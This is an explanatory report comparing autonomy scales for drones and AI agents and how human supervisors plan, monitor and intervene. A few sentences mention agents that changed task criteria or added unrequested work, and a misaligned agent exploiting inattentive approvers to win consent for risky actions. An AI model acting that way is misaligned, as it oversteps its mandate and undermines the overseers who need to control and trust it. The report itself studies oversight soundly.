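# Autonomy levels and human oversight in uncrewed aircraft and AI agents

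## Uncrewed aircraft, AI agents and the people who supervise them

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, has no pilot on board; a person flies or supervises it from elsewhere. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. The two technologies have little in common, but the person's role is much the same with both. The person sets a task, then watches from a distance while the machine carries out a long chain of actions. Often one person watches several machines at once.

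Drones inspect infrastructure, survey land, work on farms and deliver packages. The United States had more than 860,000 drone registrations by August 2024, according to *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), a planning document from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AI agents are newer, and much of the research on supervising them concerns programmers, who use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and change software. Engineers have studied the supervision of automatic machinery since the 1960s, and several 2026 studies of AI agents directly use concepts from that research.

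### How a drone carries out a command

A delivery drone measures its own position, height, tilt and speed with sensors. The autopilot repeatedly compares those measurements with target values and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to correct any difference. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) gives the example of a flight control system that runs through 30 decision cycles a second. The mission software holds the route as a list of waypoints (positions the aircraft must pass through) and gives the autopilot its next target. The command link, a radio or data connection, joins the aircraft to a ground station, where a supervisor reads displays and enters commands.

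The design determines how far down this chain the supervisor can reach. Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* contrasted two military drones: a crew on the ground flew the Predator with stick and rudder, while the Global Hawk offered only limited manual control. Distance is part of the reason. The National Research Council recounts that satellite links let crews sit very far from their aircraft, but the signal delay ruled out flying by hand in real time, and the first Global Hawk ground station, in 1998, had no stick or pedals.

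US civil regulation may go the same way. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, in which nobody on the ground keeps the aircraft in view. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the people in charge of a flight would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying directly, and industry groups objected that this effectively rules out manual piloting. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

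### How an AI agent carries out a task

A person gives an AI agent a goal in everyday language. The agent's model receives the goal and a description of the tools it may use, such as tools for reading files, running commands or sending messages. It then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with particular inputs. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the loop continues until the model finishes, reaches a limit or a person stops it.

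The surrounding software also controls permissions. It can allow a call, refuse it, or hold it at an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a human allows the next action. An agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so. Capability (what a system is able to do unaided) and permission (what it is allowed to do unaided) can differ in aircraft too. Eding Yi makes the point in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that air taxi software able to work out a new route in mid-flight does not necessarily have the authority to take it.

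The National Research Council describes autonomy, in a person or a machine, as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This cycle describes both drones and AI agents. But on a typical drone, engineers decide in advance which software follows the route and which keeps the aircraft level. In an agent, one model usually interprets the goal, makes the plan, chooses each action and judges the result, so misreading the goal can affect every later step.

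### The five jobs of a supervisor

The standard account of what the human does in such arrangements comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a two-day workshop of nine experts, defines supervisory control as everything a person does when interacting, through a computer, with a complex and semi-automatic process. The name comes from offices, where a manager gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The simplest case in the report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic doors.

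Sheridan's supervisor has five jobs, which form a cycle:

- Plan: decide what the computer is to do, and when it should stop.
- Instruct: put the plan into a form that the computer can carry out.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: break into automatic control to end a task, start another or deal with an emergency.
- Learn: take from the experience whatever will make the next plan better.

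The supervisor alternates between watching and adjusting at very short intervals, returns to instructing after an intervention, and applies lessons to the next plan only after a long delay. Another version of the list of supervisory jobs, published by HFES, the professional society for human factors, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This is sensible, since a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what.

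When a drone carries a parcel from a depot to a garden a few kilometres away, its supervisor plans a route and checks that the aircraft can fly it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), planning also includes defining a "flight geography" for normal flight, a "contingency volume" around it in which contingency procedures apply, and a buffer on the ground in case the aircraft leaves both. The supervisor then instructs the aircraft by entering waypoints, heights and speeds. These instructions can have unintended effects that the supervisor doesn't notice. Olson and Wuennenberg note that in conventional airliners, a change to the horizontal route can also alter the vertical one, and that crews find it particularly hard to spot automation doing more than they asked.

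During flight, the supervisor monitors the drone's position, height, battery and link. Research on airline cockpits suggests that people check the displays they expect to change just after they enter a command, and that a deviation they miss in that first check is hard to catch later. If a crane now stands on the route, the supervisor intervenes by sending a new waypoint or ordering the drone home. Many designs have no control stick, so intervening means giving new instructions under time pressure. Learning happens after landing, when the supervisor moves the route away from the crane.

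Supervising a coding task involves the same jobs, but they take a different form. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. One developer, who was adding a dashboard and delete features to an application with Claude Code, described revising the plan with an AI until satisfied and only then handing over the work. Another participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching." Because the agent reads ordinary language, the plan also serves as its instructions.

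While the agent worked, developers spent some of the time reading its reasoning, commands and file changes. They spent the rest waiting, and several used that time to brief other agents, do unrelated work or watch YouTube. Park and colleagues treated waiting as a separate stage. They also made a separate stage of review, the inspection of finished work, which Sheridan had counted as part of monitoring. During review, the dashboard developer looked for "the gap between my intent and the result." Developers closed such gaps by prompting the agent again, or by fixing the code themselves when that was quicker. Some then recorded the lesson in a file of standing instructions for the agent to read on later tasks.

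Park and colleagues also sorted 1,114 excerpts from 30 Reddit threads by the stage of supervision they described. Of these, 366 described review and 73 described monitoring. The counts are weak evidence of how developers spend their time, because they measure what developers write about, in threads chosen for discussing supervision a lot. But they fit the argument of *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, that effective supervision shifts to planning beforehand and learning afterwards because people find monitoring hard to sustain.

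The comparison with office staff has also been applied to AI agents. Across the two studies behind *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for one developer running several coding agents, six participants described coordinating agents as a form of managing people. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because managing people depends on relationships, mutual accountability and professional development, which have no obvious equivalent with an agent.

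### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means that a machine performs a specific task that a person could otherwise do. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a human deciding or checking at the moment of action. For example, an autopilot automates the task of holding a steady height, and its autonomy depends on whether anyone is checking while it does so.

Aviation bodies use "autonomous" in several other ways. In EU drone law, an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, has used a similar definition. The National Research Council called ICAO's wording "unfortunate" because designers of civil and military drones let the crew intervene whenever it is in contact with the aircraft. The Council preferred to speak of an aircraft that does not *require*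 intervention. In *Regulations on UAS (drone) explained* (2020), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, uses "autonomous" only for drones that can handle unforeseen emergencies with the help of AI, and calls drones that fly a preset route "automatic".

Shively (2017), in *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for an ICAO panel, used predictability to distinguish automation from autonomy instead. Software that always gives the same output for the same input is automation, even when the pilot cannot intervene because the command link to the aircraft is lost. A drone flying home on preset rules is therefore automated by this test, although it has a great deal of autonomy under the definition given above until the link returns. The difference matters for AI agents because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so it does not count as automation under Shively's test. Shively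 did not expect any part of a civil drone to be autonomous in this sense in the short term. Much of aviation's evidence about supervision therefore comes from people watching predictable machines, and applying it to agents requires some care.

A simpler vocabulary describes the human's role. A person is *in the loop* if the system needs approval for each action, *on the loop* if the person can watch and veto, and *out of the loop* if the person has no role while the system acts. For example, a drone that detects another aircraft ahead may need to turn. With a human in the loop, it proposes the turn and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it turns, but the supervisor can override it. With the human out of the loop, it turns and nobody can override it. The same three arrangements are possible for an AI agent about to delete a folder.

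Olson and Wuennenberg point out that the consent of a supervisor in the loop means little without the information and time to judge the proposal, and both run short when another aircraft is close. Being on the loop may demand more of the supervisor, who has to recognise what the system is doing and why before deciding whether to stop it. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a supervisor who has full power to intervene but has lost track of events.

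These labels apply to tasks, and applying one to a whole machine is misleading. A drone may navigate between waypoints by itself while its pilot operates the radio manually, and it may need manual control for take-off and landing, as Shively observes. Scales of autonomy add finer grades to the three positions but have the same problem.

### Who the "operator" is

In the older engineering literature, including Sheridan's, the operator is the person at the controls, but in aviation law it is usually somebody else. EASA explains that when a pilot works for a drone company, the pilot is the "remote pilot" and the company is the "drone operator"; a hobbyist is both. Under the proposed Part 108, the operator, rather than a pilot, would be responsible for the safety of the operation. The FAA would hold the operator liable for unsafe outcomes, although individuals would remain accountable for their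 own actions.

This report uses *supervisor* for the person who watches a system and may intervene, and *operating organisation* for the company or body that runs the aircraft or deploys the agent. Under Part 108, the "flight coordinator" would be the supervisor in Sheridan's sense, overseeing the aircraft in flight and stepping in if necessary. The "operations supervisor", despite the title, would answer for the overall safety of the operation and the training of its staff. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

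### Where drones and agents differ

A supervisor can usually pause an AI agent between two steps, but a drone in flight cannot be paused in the same way. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay up, and a hovering one drains its battery while it waits, so an order to stop has to be an order to do something else, such as circle, turn back or land. Somebody has to plan that manoeuvre before take-off, because the link may fail just when the supervisor needs it. Pausing an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a message.

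Drones also work within limits that somebody has set and checked. The proposed Part 108 would cap weight at 1,320 pounds and altitude at 400 feet, and would require manufacturers to show that their designs meet industry standards. Battery capacity also limits how far a drone can fly. An agent with access to a command line is far less constrained, and developers set its limits themselves for each task. In the posts that Park and colleagues collected, one developer wrote a "change contract" listing the files the agent could alter and what it must not touch. Other developers reported agents that changed the criteria as they worked or added work nobody had asked for.

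Supervisors also have a harder time telling whether an agent is on course. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that Sheridan's framework was developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. If a drone is fifty metres off its route, the display can show the error. With a program, someone has to read and test the code to find out whether it does what its developer intended, and an agent can produce code faster than anyone can read it. An autopilot also makes corrections too quickly for a person to follow, but they all serve a height and a heading that the supervisor can check at a glance. An agent's steps have no such summary, and any one command among hundreds may be the one that matters.

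Developers can leave most of the checking until the end because new code is usually a draft until somebody accepts it. Parcel flights and agents that make payments or change live systems have no draft stage, so habits that work well for programmers may not work for them.

For any drone or agent, there are four things to establish: who does what, and which actions wait for a human decision; who notices trouble, and from what signs; who takes over, by what means and with how much time; and who answers for the harm if the person formally responsible had neither the time nor the information to prevent it, which the World Economic Forum article warns can happen.

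## Scales of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale that describes how a human and a machine divide a task. It is meant to show which actions each performs and which require a human decision. Engineers and regulators have built several scales that measure different things. For example, level 4 on the oldest scale means that the computer suggests an action and leaves the rest to the human, while level 4 on the scale that drone regulators published in 2023 means that the drone performs the whole task without anyone having to watch.

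### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and William Verplank introduced their scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. Sheridan later reworded it with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In substance, the later version runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
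2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
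10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

If a supervisor is too busy or distracted to respond, or is cut off by a lost radio link, a proposed action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Suppose a drone's software makes 100 proposals, three of them bad, and the supervisor reaches only 80 in time but judges those 80 perfectly. At level 5, the other 20 proposals lapse and no bad one takes effect. At level 6, all 20 take effect, and on average 0.6 of them will be bad.

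Level 5 is not always safer, though. A drone can usually wait for permission to lower a parcel, but it usually can't wait for permission to avoid another aircraft, because it keeps flying towards that aircraft while it waits. Which of the two levels is better for a task depends on whether an unchecked action or no action would be worse.

The scale also does not specify how long the veto period should last. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the later version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Veto periods of two seconds and two minutes both count as level 6, although hardly anyone could read a proposal in two seconds, let alone judge it.

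Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same freedom to act and differ only in what the human finds out. None of the ten levels specifies whether the human has to keep watching, how difficult the task is or how often the computer makes mistakes. *Automation in Aircraft Systems* (2023), an online introduction to the subject, numbers a similar scale from 0 to 9, so its level 9 is complete autonomy rather than one step short of it.

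### The four stages of a task

Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. Before anyone can choose, somebody or something has to find out what is going on. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which divides a task into four stages:

- Acquiring information: sensing and recording what is there.
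- Analysing information: working out what it means and what is likely to happen.
- Deciding: selecting one of the possible actions.
- Acting: carrying out the selected action.

Each stage gets its own grade, so the result is a profile instead of a single number. For example, a delivery drone hovering over a garden films the ground automatically, and its software marks anything that looks like a person or a dog. The supervisor then decides whether to go ahead, and an automatic winch lowers the parcel. Automation is low in the third stage, the decision, and high in the other three. A grade on the ten-level scale would reflect only the decision, and not how much the supervisor depends on the software to interpret the images.

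Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also used their model to advise designers on how much to automate. They said designers should first ask how a given level of automation would affect the human's workload, skill, trust in the machine and situation awareness, meaning the person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. On these criteria, they accepted high automation of the two information stages if the system was reliable, but recommended less for decisions where a mistake could have severe consequences.

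In practice, the stages are less separate than they look. If the software filters out a faint shape in the camera image as noise, the supervisor never learns that there was a decision to make. When a machine has already filtered the evidence, leaving the decision to a human is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### ALFUS: three axes

Both of these schemes leave out how hard the job is, which a working group organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to include. The group first met in 2003 and drew on more than 20 government organisations, most of them interested in military robots on land, at sea and in the air. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines the terms, and a companion volume, completed in December 2007, sets out the measurements.

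The companion volume uses a washing machine to explain the problem. The machine needs no human during a wash cycle, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous, because the task is simple and nothing in its surroundings changes. ALFUS therefore grades a vehicle on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers such things as the number of subtasks, the precision required, the need to cooperate with other vehicles and the amount of replanning on the way.
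- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and how fast conditions change.
- Human independence covers how little the vehicle needs people, for example in planning the mission or intervening during it.

The group proposed measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to the vehicle by the number that would be correct. A drone over open farmland that can safely fly in any of 20 directions scores 20 ÷ 20 = 1. Between buildings, where only four of the 20 directions are safe, it scores 5. If no direction is safe, the score is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out (a wide bridge and a narrow one can both score 1), so the group suggested recording difficulty separately.

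One of the main measures of human independence is the share of mission time that a person spends interacting with the vehicle. On the NIST group's draft scale from 0 to 10, the person supplies waypoints around level 1 and interacts for 66 to 95 per cent of the time. Around level 4, the person approves decisions and sets tactical goals, interacting for 36 to 65 per cent of the time. Around level 7, the person gives only strategic goals and interacts for 6 to 35 per cent of the time, and at level 10 interaction approaches zero. These figures are a poor measure of attention, because a supervisor who touches the controls twice in an hour may have had to watch the screen throughout. The group left it to later work to separate time spent monitoring from time spent controlling.

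ALFUS combines its measurements by weighted averages, which can give misleading scores. In the group's own worked example, a subtask scores 6 on one measure with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2, giving (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights and give 7.1. By the example's method, a vehicle with full marks on both measures would score 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The group listed what the weights should add up to as an open issue. It also recognised that an average is sometimes unsuitable, because a vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out a complex manoeuvre, however well it plans. In that case, the lower score should count.

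Adding up the axis scores causes a similar problem. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence total 15, but so do 2, 5 and 8, for a vehicle that does easy work almost alone, and 7, 2 and 6, for one that does hard work in a simple setting. The group generally thought that a single number oversimplified autonomy, and its diagram of the framework greys out the overall index.

ALFUS also measures a vehicle's capability, whereas Sheridan's levels mostly describe what a machine is permitted to do. NIST defines autonomy as the vehicle's "own ability" to sense, plan, decide and act towards its goals.

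### The JARUS levels

Regulators have generally preferred short scales with fewer measurements. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators, issued one in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023). The paper assesses what each level means for the manufacturer, the operating organisation, the pilot, service providers and the regulator.

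EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the scheme, explains its six levels through the control of airspeed:

- Level 0, manual operation: the pilot works the throttle without any measurement of airspeed.
- Level 1, assisted operation: a display shows the airspeed and its limits, and the pilot adjusts the throttle.
- Level 2, task reduction: the pilot sets an airspeed, and the machine adjusts the throttle to reach it.
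- Level 3, supervised automation: the machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot supervises.
- Level 4, manage by exception: the machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches a limit.
- Level 5, full automation: nobody expects the pilot to monitor or intervene at any stage of the flight.

The machine does much the same work at levels 3 and 4, but the pilot has to monitor it continuously at level 3 and only has to be available at level 4. Sheridan's scale does not include this distinction, which matters a great deal when deciding how many people to employ. Level 4 also creates a new difficulty, because the person who receives the alert has not been following events.

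A JARUS level applies only within an operational design domain, the conditions a function was designed for. A drone might control its own airspeed at level 4 in light wind but need closer supervision in a gale. The domain also helps with compound functions such as "follow-me" mode, in which a drone keeps a moving person in view by sensing the person, controlling its flight and responding to obstacles. EU Drone Port notes that each of these tasks can have its own level, and the mode as a whole can have another.

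### EASA's Levels 0 to 3

EASA's scale is specific to AI and covers all of aviation, not only drones. Its concept papers are provisional guidance for companies that will later need approval. Issue 02, published in March 2024, starts from the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and adds authority, defined as the ability to make decisions without another's approval. AI that supports the first two stages is Level 1A, and AI that supports the decision is Level 1B. Once the system itself decides or acts, its level depends on how much authority the human keeps.

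EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur, places a Level 0 below these, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision. The full scale is:

| Level | What the AI does | Authority the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | The AI has no link to decisions |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
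| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically while a person can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them while a person monitors and can stop every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

In EASA's example of Level 3A, a person supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. In its example of Level 2B, a "virtual co-pilot" shares tasks with the human pilot and can agree in conversation to swap them.

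Under Issue 02, a company applies the scale only to systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that has derived its behaviour from data. It grades the high-level task rather than each small function, because many small functions run without supervision in any aircraft and would raise the grade. If several levels apply, the company assigns the highest, and if it is in doubt, it assumes the higher level. The level is fixed for the life of the design. EASA contrasts this with an automation scheme, in which the level can change from one phase of flight to the next.

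How much the company has to prove depends on the level and on criticality, which is how serious the consequences of a failure would be. For the time being, EASA excluded machine learning from the most critical software, whatever its level.

Issue 02 gave detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, which EASA (2026) describes as opening the way to operations in which the human "may be either remotely present, or not present". It also covers further techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

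The draft has to reconcile the absence of a human with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes two arrangements. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the first in place of a person. The second system can catch faults in the first if the two fail in different ways. But it is a safeguard that people design in advance, which is human oversight only in a loose sense.

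### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) uses four categories of automation instead of numbered levels. The category depends on whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot has to monitor it, and whether the pilot can perform the task.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot watch? | Can the pilot do the task? |
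|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Assistive automation helps the pilot do the task. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot watches, ready to correct it or take over. The pilot doesn't need to watch alternative automation while it operates, but does the task in any conditions where the automation doesn't work. Autonomous automation gives the pilot no way to do the task, so it must recognise and handle every possible operating condition.

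Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, and the FAA uses four. One of the missing combinations is important for drones. In it, the automation can do the task, and the pilot must watch it but can't take over. The definition of supervised automation rules this out because it requires the design to let the pilot perform the task. A company therefore can't make up for weak automation by employing someone to watch a screen who can't take over.

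The FAA insists that designers automate tasks, not aircraft, and that phrases such as "autonomous aircraft" are too broad to attach requirements to. Even "navigating the aircraft" may need to be broken into smaller tasks. This is nearly the opposite of EASA's instruction not to slice a system into small functions. The FAA wants to know exactly what the pilot must be able to do, while EASA wants to prevent a system from getting a misleadingly high grade because of small functions that nobody was going to supervise.

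The FAA acknowledges that grading tasks one by one has its own weakness. A pilot has to manage all the automated tasks together and predict how they will behave in time to intervene. An aircraft with ten automated tasks may be hard to supervise even if each task is easy to supervise alone, and no category in the table covers this.

The two regulators also disagree about language. The FAA writes, "Automation is a tool, not a person," and tells designers, pilots and companies to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what the system can do. A pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to mention a problem outside its task. This concern is plausible, but the FAA cites no experiment to support it.

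EASA, by contrast, called its whole second level "human-AI teaming" in Issue 02. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that EASA's first proposed rules on AI, which followed in November 2025, also anticipate human-AI teaming. In EASA's Level 2B, the human and the system share a picture of the situation and reassign tasks as they go, so a task could move between the FAA's categories several times in one flight, and the pilot would have to keep track of which one applied.

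### Grading one delivery drone

Applying three of the scales to one imaginary but ordinary delivery drone shows how they differ in use. Its design is as follows:

- Navigation: planning software proposes a route, and the supervisor approves it before take-off. A conventional autopilot, with no machine learning, follows the route. The supervisor has to watch its progress on a map and can send a new heading or height at any time.
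- Collision avoidance: machine-learning software finds other aircraft in the camera images, chooses a turn, makes it within seconds and then alerts the supervisor. The supervisor can't see the other aircraft but can order the drone to fly home or land.
- Delivery release: machine-learning software checks that the garden is clear and proposes lowering the parcel. The supervisor looks at the same image and approves, and the winch does the rest.

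| Task | Sheridan | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 5 for choosing the route, 7 for following it | No level | Supervised |
| Collision avoidance | 7 | 3A | Autonomous |
| Delivery release | 5 | 2A | Assistive |

Navigation, the task on which the drone spends most of its flight, needs two grades on Sheridan's scale because the software waits for approval of the route but not of each steering correction. It reports the drone's position on the map as it goes. Under EASA's Issue 02, navigation has no level because the software contains no machine learning.

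Collision avoidance falls in the middle of Sheridan's scale but in the FAA's highest category. It is at Sheridan's level 7 because the computer always informs the supervisor. The FAA category depends on whether the supervisor could do the avoiding, and someone who can't see the other aircraft could not. EASA's level depends on whether the supervisor can override the drone. They can still do so by ordering it to land, so the system is at level 3A rather than 3B. The scales therefore distinguish being able to do the task from being able to end the flight, which are easy to confuse.

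Delivery release is level 5 on Sheridan's scale and assistive on the FAA's, since the system can't complete the task without the supervisor's judgement. Its EASA level is less certain because Issue 02 allows some automatic action at Level 1 but also places systems that automatically carry out a human's decision at Level 2A. EASA's instruction is to assume the higher level when in doubt, so delivery release is 2A.

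No single number describes this drone. Its four Sheridan grades average 6, the level at which the computer gives the human a limited time to veto, but no part of the drone works that way. EASA's rule of taking the highest level puts the drone at 3A if collision avoidance and release belong to the same system. That is cautious when deciding how much evidence to demand, but it doesn't show that a person approves every delivery.

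The grades also depend on procedures that a company can change without modifying the aircraft. Suppose the company stops requiring the supervisor's approval to lower each parcel, and instead lowers it unless the supervisor objects within ten seconds. Sheridan's grade for release rises from 5 to 6, and the FAA category changes from assistive to supervised. EASA's grade may well stay at 2A, because that level includes automatic decisions that a person can check and override.

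### Whether levels are worth having

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer when the result depends on how computer and human work together, and that they suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. It preferred to set out which functions belong to the human and which to the machine for each phase of a mission and each rank of the people involved.

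Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), arguing that autonomy has at least two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. These correspond closely to capability and permission. A drone with broad permission but little capability is dangerous, while a capable drone that is permitted to do little wastes its supervisor's time. A single scale could give both the same middle rating. Bradshaw and colleagues also rejected the assumption that a machine simply takes over a share of the human's work as its autonomy level rises, because automation changes the work that remains.

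There is also the practical objection that each industry has defined levels to suit its own needs, and they don't transfer well to other industries. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) warns that the levels used for cars and other transport can't be applied directly to ships.

The best defence of levels is that regulators need something to attach requirements to. A rule has to state what a manufacturer must prove and what training a pilot must have, even for aircraft that nobody has designed yet. Engineers learn more from a separate list of each design's functions, as the Defense Science Board's task force wanted, but such a list doesn't give regulators a general class of system to write the rule for. The FAA calls the automation category "a significant factor" in setting both system reliability and pilot qualifications, and EASA's levels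 help to decide which of its objectives apply.

Companies can also use autonomy levels when applying for permission to fly. Ljungren (2024) describes a study connected with an FAA waiver for the drone company Asylon, which wanted one person to fly several drones beyond visual line of sight. The study adapted the levels that SAE International, an engineering society, wrote for self-driving cars. As the level rises, the remote operator changes from a hands-on pilot to a hands-off safety monitor. The study had to define that role before it could examine how human error might contribute to an accident. The National Academies warned about borrowing a scale from cars, but this study needed the levels only to describe one person's role in one operation.

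Critics rightly object to giving a whole aircraft a single grade, and regulators have largely accepted this. JARUS grades functions and the FAA grades tasks. The FAA also notes that some organisations, including the standards body ASTM International, recommend a breakdown by function instead of discrete levels. ASTM added a new guide in July 2026. EASA still gives a whole system one level, but only to decide how much scrutiny it needs.

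The FAA's three categories are less open to the criticism than the numbered scales because each one leads to specific requirements. If the pilot must watch the automation, the design has to provide the necessary information and the company has to provide the time. If the pilot can't do the task, the automation has to handle every situation. The categories are less useful for deciding which knowledge and skills a pilot no longer needs when automation takes over a task, and the FAA says that no method for determining this exists yet.

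## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

Regulators wrote most of the scales for drones. The scales for AI agents come from researchers and companies, and most have appeared since 2023. They have to cover very different products. Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that "agent" has no standard definition, so it can describe both a program that calls a single tool and one that pursues a goal by itself over many steps.

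### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a five-level scale that several later frameworks build on. They defined autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level is named after the role of the user, who is usually a person but can be another AI agent.

To illustrate the levels, they imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

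At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, in the sense of the person at the controls. The user plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent may suggest search terms or complete a line of code, but it acts only when the user requests or accepts the action. The main difficulty for the agent is noticing when a choice depends on the user's preferences. Choosing between two data sources can look like a technical step, but an agent that chooses without telling the user has made a decision that belonged to the user.

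A Level 2 user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the steps between them. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. The user can change the agent's work directly or take over any step, for instance if the agent cites papers that don't exist. Problems tend to arise when work passes between the two. New users don't know which steps the agent does well, so they may delegate the wrong ones. A user who takes over halfway through a step needs to know what the agent has already done.

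At Level 3, the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a *consultant* who supplies expertise and preferences. The agent plans and works for long periods, stopping to ask, for example, which literature to examine more closely. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps, but may be unable to edit the work or take control. If the agent asks a question too late, it may have to redo a lot of work built on a wrong assumption. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a correction that forces many others.

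At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it can't continue alone, for example because it has failed, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires consent. The user can list such actions in advance, but unless the list is complete, the agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential. A Level 3 agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas a Level 4 agent proposes bullet points and asks for a yes or no. Users who have lost interest may approve without reading, and a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with the user's, could exploit this to get consent for risky actions.

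At Level 5, the user is an *observer* who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The agent makes every decision and works around every obstacle, so small errors can compound over many steps. Feng and colleagues say the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user would introduce errors the agent would avoid.

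### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy.

Part of this idea appeared earlier in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which held that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining which one people should use. Its scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. The scale is now mainly of historical interest, since it listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Its vocabulary can still cause confusion, because its "consultant" is an AI that helps when a human calls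 on it, whereas the consultant in the 2025 scale is the human.

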